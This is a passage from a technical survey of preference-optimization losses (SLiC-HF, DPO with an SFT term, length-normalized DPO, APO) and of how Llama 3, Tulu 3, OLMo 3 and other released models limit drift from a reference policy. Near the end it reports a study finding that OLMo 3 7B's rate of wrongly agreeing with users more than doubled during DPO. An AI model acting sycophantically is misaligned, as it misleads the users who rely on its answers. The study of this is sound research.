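The choice of target for the SFT term made little difference in SLiC-HF, but Zhao and colleagues reported no run without the term. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarize Reddit posts and measured how often a ranking model preferred its summaries to human-written ones. The model won 45.0% of comparisons before SLiC-HF training. With training pairs chosen by the same ranking model, the win rate rose to 86.2% when the SFT targets were the original human summaries and 85.5% when they were the model's own best samples. With pairs chosen by a separate reward model, the figures were 82.4%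 and 83.5%. They add that a KL penalty had performed about as well as the SFT term in earlier work on SLiC.

Even with the supervised term, summaries grew from 24 words on average to about 38 when the pairs came from the model's own samples. When the pairs came from human comparisons of other models' summaries, the length kept increasing throughout training, although the loss declined as expected. Zhao and colleagues had to use the ranking model to pick a checkpoint, whose summaries averaged 41 words. They suspect that text from other models caused the problem.

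### Direct preference methods

The largest reported benefit of the supervised term in a direct preference method is in mathematics. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 20 to 30 solutions to each problem, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and trained the model with DPO plus an SFT term on the correct solution. The table compares accuracy after one round of training on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition mathematics (MATH).

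| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

Supervised training before DPO did not replace the SFT term in the combined loss. It gave slightly worse results on GSM8K and MATH than DPO alone, probably because nothing kept the chosen solutions likely once DPO began. SFT alone raised the probability of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, since the same model had written both and they resembled each other. The combined loss made correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

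Pang and colleagues tracked the probability of the chosen solutions during training. On GSM8K, it fell under DPO and rose when the SFT term was added. On ARC-Challenge and MATH, DPO left it almost unchanged, but accuracy rose by 5 points on ARC-Challenge and not at all on MATH. Falling likelihood therefore cannot explain all of DPO's poor results. With new pairs in each round, DPO with the SFT term eventually reached 81.6% on GSM8K, 86.7% on ARC-Challenge and 20.8% on MATH, but Pang and colleagues tested DPO without the term only in the first round.

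The benefit was smaller for general chat. Liu and colleagues derived the SFT term from an adversarial objective and tested it in 2024 on two Zephyr-series SFT models of about 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr beta | SFT only | 7.19% | 5.09 |
| Zephyr beta | DPO | 21.15% | 7.28 |
| Zephyr beta | DPO with an SFT term | 23.28% | 7.38 |
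| Zephyr gemma | SFT only | 8.35% | 7.27 |
| Zephyr gemma | DPO | 15.36% | 7.69 |
| Zephyr gemma | DPO with an SFT term | 15.51% | 7.92 |

The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates. In direct comparisons on 150 held-out prompts, GPT-4 favored the version with the SFT term over plain DPO by 56% to 44% for one model and 54% to 46% for the other. With so few prompts, the standard error is about four points. All the differences favor the version with the SFT term, but most are small.

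The same experiment shows that quality can rise while chosen responses become less likely. Plain DPO steadily lowered their log probability, yet its responses beat the SFT model's in 77% of comparisons for Zephyr beta and 67% for Zephyr gemma. Adding the SFT term kept the log probability notably higher but improved quality much less than DPO itself had. In the forward-KL curves of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, a moderate fall in likelihood likewise coincided with better summaries.

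ORPO contains an SFT term, and Cho and colleagues included it in a 2025 comparison of methods. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the chosen responses from UltraFeedback, then applied each method and measured how well the model followed instructions on the IFEval benchmark. DPO scored 25.25, ORPO 25.81 and DPO with an SFT term 25.95. For Qwen2.5-7B, the SFT term raised DPO's score from 72.73 to 73.53. Each score comes from a single run on 541 prompts, so differences of less than a point establish little. Cho and colleagues did not run ORPO without its SFT term, so their comparison does not show what that term contributes. CPO (contrastive preference optimization), a method for machine translation, also includes an SFT term. Razin and colleagues extend their theory of displacement to CPO but do not test the extension.

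### Choosing the weight

Published weights on the SFT loss are hard to compare because some losses sum the token log probabilities and others average them. Pang and colleagues tried weights from 0.25 to 2 and chose 1, with the SFT loss divided by the length of the response. For a 200-token solution, this equals a weight of 0.005 on the total log probability. With their beta of 0.1, DPO's weight on the chosen response's log probability starts at 0.05, ten times as large, and falls to 0.005 when the gap $h$ reaches about 29 nats.

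Cho and colleagues estimate that, at the same nominal settings, the SFT term is at least ten times as strong as the DPO term, assuming a loss summed over tokens. But with either kind of loss, only the DPO term weakens during training, so a long enough run becomes mostly supervised training.

They demonstrated this with an extreme run, training the 0.5-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback at a high learning rate. With an SFT weight of 1, the probability of the chosen responses approached 100%, a clear sign of overfitting. The KL from the reference policy became large both with and without the SFT term. A normal run makes one to three passes over far more data, so this experiment shows what can go wrong but not how severe it usually is.

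The best weight for chat seems to be much lower than for mathematics. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five weights between 0.01 and 0.5 and got the best AlpacaEval 2.0 score at 0.03. The sweep stopped at 0.5 because the weighted SFT loss was then about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. DPO's loss always starts at $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so the unweighted SFT loss must have been about 1.4. That is plausible as an average per token but far too small for a sum over a whole response. On the same per-token scale, Pang and colleagues' weight for reasoning is more than thirty times the best weight for chat.

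Loss terms of equal size can also have gradients of different sizes. For example, with 300-token responses and a beta of 0.01, an SFT loss averaged over tokens and weighted by 0.5 pushes up the chosen response's log-probability only a third as strongly as the DPO loss does at the start of training. Comparing the two gradients is a better way to tell which term dominates.

Some methods avoid pushing probabilities in one direction indefinitely. DPO-Positive adds a penalty only while a chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference policy. In the 100-pass run, it raised the probability of the chosen responses and kept the KL low. Cho and colleagues' method, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its probabilities under the trained policy and the reference policy. This limits how much the loss can fall as the rejected response's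 probability approaches zero. With an equal mixture, the chosen response keeps at least half of its reference probability as long as the loss on a single pair keeps falling. Bounded DPO also kept the KL low in that run, and it beat DPO with an SFT term on IFEval by 1.2 and 0.8 points at the two model sizes.

### Drift, likelihood and quality

A supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term can reduce drift from the reference policy, raise the probability of the chosen responses or improve the model's results. Researchers often treat evidence for one of these effects as evidence for the others. The table shows what each study measured.

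| Study | Drift from the reference | Probability of chosen responses | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiss and colleagues, RRHF variant | Not measured | Not measured | Much better with the term |
| Zhao and colleagues, SLiC-HF | Not measured | Not measured | No run without the term |
| Pang and colleagues, reasoning | Not measured | Higher with the term | 2 to 11 points better |
| Liu and colleagues, chat | Not measured | Higher with the term | Slightly better |
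| Razin and colleagues, refusals | Not measured | Fell under plain DPO | Term prevented the drop in refusals |
| Cho and colleagues, 100-pass run | Large with and without the term | Much higher with the term | Not measured |
| Cho and colleagues, ordinary runs | Not measured | Not measured | No clear difference |

The evidence is strongest that the SFT term raises the probability of chosen responses, which it does almost by construction. Evidence about its effect on quality is mixed, and there is almost none about its effect on drift. Only Cho and colleagues, among the studies in the table, measured KL, and they found no sign that the term kept the policy close to the reference. The case that the SFT term limits drift is therefore mainly theoretical.

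Performance on unrelated tasks is an indirect check of drift, since harmful drift should damage skills that the preference data don't cover. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO lowered the average score of Mistral-7B-Instruct on seven knowledge and common-sense benchmarks by 2.8 points, while a version with length normalization and a term that maintains probability mass lowered it by 1.0 point. That term differs from an SFT loss, but the result suggests that preventing a fall in likelihood can also protect other skills.

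### Why the studies disagree

Pang and colleagues found that adding an SFT term raised the GSM8K score by 11 points, while others found little or no benefit. The difference could be due to the task, the quality of the chosen responses or their source, but no study varied one of these while holding the others fixed.

The effect of the SFT term depends on the task. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) found that the term brought DPO modest gains on GSM8K but no consistent benefit on summarization. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which trains models that read images, also reports that the effect varies by task. But the task cannot be the whole explanation, because Cho and colleagues found no gain on GSM8K. In their test, the SFT term changed accuracy from 27.45% to 26.91%, a difference within the noise.

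The effect of the supervised term may depend on the task partly because the chosen responses differ in quality. A chosen solution in mathematics has the right answer and is worth imitating, but a chosen chat response is only the better of two, and a policy that moves probability away from both may be moving it toward something better. The supervised target doesn't seem to need to be very good, though, since SLiC-HF worked equally well with human summaries and with the model's own samples.

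In an experiment by Hiss and colleagues, an SFT term with a correct target did not protect the policy from misleading comparisons. They trained their RRHF variant on GSM8K problems that the base model had solved in all eight attempts, so every response was correct. When the base model ranked the solutions, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 55.4% despite the SFT term. When a stronger model ranked them, accuracy rose to 70.3%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary SFT. The base model's rankings tended to disagree with the stronger model's, so the ranking term probably caused the drop.

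The source of the responses is the explanation that best fits the contrast on GSM8K. If a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, the distribution of its own correct solutions is only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, from the model. An SFT term on those solutions pulls toward a nearby target and can act as a restraint. If another model wrote the solutions, and the reference policy gives each token a log probability 0.5 nats lower on average than that model did, the target for a 200-token solution is 100 nats away, and the SFT term itself causes drift.

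Pang and colleagues used the model's own solutions and some human-written ones, and they caution that the SFT term may not be necessary when the responses come from elsewhere. Cho and colleagues used a ready-made dataset. However, the two experiments also differed in model size (70 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, respectively), and Liu and colleagues got small gains in chat with responses written by other models.

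The source also affects how similar the two responses are. Responses written by the same model, as in the refusal experiment, are often similar. DPO is most likely to lower the probability of the chosen response in such pairs, so an SFT term is most useful there. This would explain why the term helped most in mathematics and with refusals, where the pairs came from the model itself and the chosen response was worth imitating.

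## Which constraints the developers of released models use

To keep a model close to the reference policy, developers of released models typically combine a reference term with the choice of pairs and the length of training, and they sometimes add an SFT term. Meta used all four for Llama 3, which it released in 2024.

### Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta collected new human comparisons and trained a reward model on all those gathered so far. It then sampled responses from its best recent model, typically 10 to 30 per prompt, and kept the one with the highest reward for each prompt. Finally, it ran supervised training on these responses and other data, followed by DPO.

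A single selection of this size moves the policy by at most 1.4 to 2.4 nats. Repeated selection can move it further, but Meta retrained the reward model with fresh labels in every round. Meta also describes the SFT stage as fine-tuning pretrained checkpoints. If every round starts from those checkpoints, drift from one round carries over to the next only through the data.

For DPO, Meta used a beta of 0.1 and added an SFT term on the chosen responses with a weight of 0.2. Meta says it added the term to maintain the desired formatting and to stop chosen responses from losing probability. The responses in its preference data average 284 tokens. At the start of training, if the SFT loss is averaged over tokens, DPO pushes up the probability of a chosen response of that length about 70 times as strongly as the SFT term does. If the loss is summed, the SFT term is four times as strong as DPO.

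Meta also excluded special formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, from the DPO loss. When these tokens were included, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of a response or stopped abruptly. Meta hypothesizes that the loss pushes the probability of the same token both up and down, because the token appears in both the preferred and the rejected response.

This could cause both faults because the push on a token's score is proportional to one minus its probability. If the policy gives the end marker a probability of 0.99 in the chosen response and 0.60 in the rejected one, the upward push is 0.01 and the downward push is 0.40, so the marker tends to become less likely and responses run too long. If the probabilities are swapped, the marker becomes more likely and responses end too soon.

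Meta also restrained the policy through its choice of pairs. It ran DPO mainly on the latest comparisons, so that the responses resembled what the current policy would write, and discarded pairs whose responses were too similar to each other. It also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings.

An observation from Llama 3 supports the idea that short training limits how far a model moves from the reference policy. DPO on short conversations did not harm the model's ability to handle long documents, and Meta suspects this is because DPO took fewer steps than SFT, which ran for about 9,000 steps.

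### Tulu 3 and length-normalized DPO

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, published a simpler recipe four months later in *Tulu 3* (2024). Its preference stage has no SFT term and divides each log ratio by the length of the response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

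Ai2 set beta to 5, which is usually no stricter than Llama 3's 0.1 because the equivalent beta in ordinary DPO falls as responses get longer. For two responses of $n$ tokens each, the equivalent is $5/n$, or 0.1 for 50 tokens, 0.025 for 200 and 0.01 for 500. For answers of a few hundred tokens, the setting is therefore close to the values that did best in the beta sweep described earlier.

The Tulu team chose this loss after training an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback with each of several losses and comparing the resulting models' average scores over a set of benchmarks.

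| Loss | Beta | Learning rate | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
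| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

With three passes at the higher learning rate, raising beta from 5 to 15 only brought the score back to that of the SFT checkpoint. Keeping beta at 5 and stopping after one pass raised the score by 3.9 points, and a smaller learning rate raised it by 2.7. In this test, the implicit constraints of fewer passes or a smaller learning rate helped more than strengthening the explicit constraint with a larger beta.

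SimPO fell below the SFT checkpoint at both settings, even though it made fewer updates, with one pass and batches four times as large. This is some evidence that the reference term matters, but SimPO's margin or the difference in betas could also explain the result. The result also conflicts with published scores in which SimPO beat DPO on chat benchmarks, so it may depend on the starting model or on what the benchmarks measure.

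PPO scored 54.5 and 55.5 in the same test. In a later comparison, PPO performed almost as well as DPO but took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. Ai2 chose DPO largely for this reason.

Pairs gave better results when one response came from the SFT model than when other models wrote both. However, only 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs in the final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model are labeled as having a reused prompt and a response from the SFT model.

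### OLMo 3 and other recipes from 2025 and 2026

Ai2 kept length-normalized DPO for later models. Its *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) announcement names an updated Tulu recipe. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) both train OLMo 2 models on Ai2's preference data, using this loss with a beta of 5.

The same beta appears in OLMo 3, a family that includes "Think" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and "Instruct" models, which answer directly. For a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, it corresponds to an ordinary DPO beta of only 0.0005. The small learning rate probably does more than this beta to keep the Think models close to the reference policy. It is 8 × 10⁻⁸ for the 7-billion-parameter Think model, less than a tenth of the rate for the Instruct model of the same size.

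The preference pairs come mostly from other models. For the Think models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, took each chosen response from Qwen3 32B and each rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, reasoning that a clear difference in quality matters more than the quality of either response. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint that averaged 70.3. Further supervised training on the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

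In that experiment, the chosen responses were poor targets for imitation, and an SFT term would have pulled the policy toward them. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that these responses were weaker than the data the checkpoint had already learned from. The experiment did not test DPO with an SFT term, so a small weight on that term might have done no harm.

The OLMo team relied on early stopping instead. Scores on different tasks peaked after different amounts of preference data and then fell, so the team tuned the dataset size along with the learning rate. The final runs made one pass over 150,000 to 260,000 pairs, or about 1,200 to 2,000 updates. For the Instruct models, the team also limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected chat responses to 100 tokens, because the policy otherwise learned to write longer responses.

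Some developers move the weights back toward the starting point after training. EngGPT2's developers trained the 16-billion-parameter Italian and English model with anchored preference optimization (APO), then averaged the SFT checkpoint with several checkpoints from the preference run (*EngGPT2*, 2026). They tried many weightings, which scored about the same, and chose one dominated by the SFT checkpoint.

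If training changes the weights only slightly, a merge that keeps a quarter of that change would cut KL to about a sixteenth. The merged EngGPT2 still scored 6.6 points higher than the SFT model on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark, and solved 70% of a set of competition mathematics problems, up from 53%. These gains suggest that the policy didn't need to be as far from the SFT model as it was after training.

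Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) is an earlier example with 3 billion parameters. According to Weights & Biases, its developers merged the APO weights with an earlier checkpoint to preserve performance on long inputs.

The loss in APO's "zero" version is $-\sigma(\beta\log z_w)+\sigma(\beta\log z_l)$, where $z$ is again a response's probability divided by its reference probability. Unlike DPO's loss, it depends on each response's own change and not just on the gap $h$. The policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ have the same DPO loss, but with a beta of 1 their APO losses are −0.127 and −0.005, so APO favors $\pi_1$, which stayed close to the reference.

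EngGPT2's developers also took all their preference prompts from the SFT data to avoid drift between stages. The Tulu team had found that new prompts worked slightly better than reused ones and that a mixture worked best, so this precaution may make the results slightly worse.

Other developers still use the SFT term. The developers of Ling, a 300-billion-parameter model, added one to DPO (*Every FLOP Counts*, 2025). They also ran an extra DPO phase to repair formatting, masking everything except the formatting so that the loss would not penalize valid reasoning in rejected responses. Meta had done the opposite and masked only the formatting tokens. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes an 8-billion-parameter model for judging other models' answers, reports trying SFT weights of 0.5 and 1 and choosing 1.

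| Model | Loss | Beta | SFT weight | Passes | Source of the responses | Reported comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | DPO, formatting tokens masked | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | Recent Llama 3 models, with some human edits | PPO cost more and did worse |
| Tulu 3 (2024) | Length-normalized DPO | 5 | None | 1 | SFT model and many others | Losses, betas, passes, sources |
| Selene Mini (2025) | DPO | – | 1 | 1 | – | SFT weights of 0.5 and 1 |
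| Ling (2025) | DPO | – | Yes | – | Best and worst of several samples | Extra DPO phase reduced formatting errors |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | APO, then merging | – | – | – | Other models | – |
| OLMo 3 Think (2025) | Length-normalized DPO | 5 | None | 1 | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | SFT on chosen responses did harm |
| OLMo 3 Instruct (2025) | Length-normalized DPO | 5 | None | 1 | Qwen3 pairs and a pool of models | Amount of data, length limits |
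| EngGPT2 (2026) | APO, then merging | – | – | 1 | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | Merge weights |

The learning rates range from 7 × 10⁻⁸ for the larger OLMo 3 Think model to 10⁻⁵ for Llama 3, a factor of more than 100. Developers agree most on training for a single pass over the data.

### Reinforcement learning after the preference stage

Llama 3's training ends with the preference stage, while SmolLM3 and EngGPT2 add model merging after it. Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 follow the preference stage with reinforcement learning, mainly on tasks where a program can check the answer. These two models differ in how their training treats the KL penalty.

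Tulu 3 keeps the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, with a coefficient of 0.05 for the 8-billion-parameter model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the paper gives 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another. In development runs, a weaker penalty let the policy move further from its starting point, and its average benchmark score usually fell. The team also released checkpoints from before the end of each run.

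Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty for OLMo 3. They call this common practice and say it allows larger updates without causing overoptimization or instability. They kept PPO-style clipping, and the KL divergence from the reference policy still grew gradually during training.

The two findings may be compatible. Tulu 3's clearest case of overoptimization came from training on grade-school mathematics alone. When the OLMo team trained only on verifiable instructions, AlpacaEval scores fell as scores on those instructions rose, but training on a mixture of domains avoided this tradeoff. Varied prompts may therefore partly substitute for a KL penalty. Even with varied prompts, OLMo 3.1 Instruct 32B's AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7% to 59.8% during reinforcement learning.

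DPO has since become rare among the strongest open models. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers and Nathan Lambert, who both worked on OLMo 3, describe its use of DPO as an exception among leading recipes, most of which now use reinforcement learning rewards to handle preferences. Rejection sampling has lasted longer. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, uses it to build supervised data between two stages of reinforcement learning.

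Several 2026 models, including MiMo Flash v2, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, use reverse KL as a training target. Their developers train specialist teachers, for example in mathematics or coding, then have one student model generate responses and minimize its reverse KL to the relevant teacher on each token. Because the teacher has already moved away from its own starting point, staying close to it does not limit the student's drift from its initial policy.

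### What adoption can and cannot establish

A released model is good evidence that its settings work at scale as part of the whole recipe. Llama 3 had up to 405 billion parameters, far more than the models in most ablations, so its SFT term and beta of 0.1 are at least compatible with strong results at that size. But Meta changed the loss, the data and the weights together, so no one can tell from the results which change limited drift. Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 reached good results without an SFT term, which shows only that other constraints can be enough.

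Cost and organization also shape these choices. Lambert says Ai2's three-stage recipe was simple partly because the institute could not coordinate as many people as a large company can. A team may also keep a setting because its earlier model used it, as Ai2 did when it carried a beta of 5 from Tulu 3 to OLMo 3.

A model can score well on benchmarks and still change in unwanted ways that its developers did not select against. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how readily models wrongly agree with users. In OLMo 3 7B, the rate more than doubled during the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the Qwen3 pairs alone produced a higher rate than training on pairs that a GPT model had judged, so the source of the data affected the result even when the kind of loss was the same.

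Closed developers disclose much less. In summarizing their 2024 recipes, Lambert reports only that they used many stages of RLHF, and he guesses at the current balance between human and synthetic preference data.
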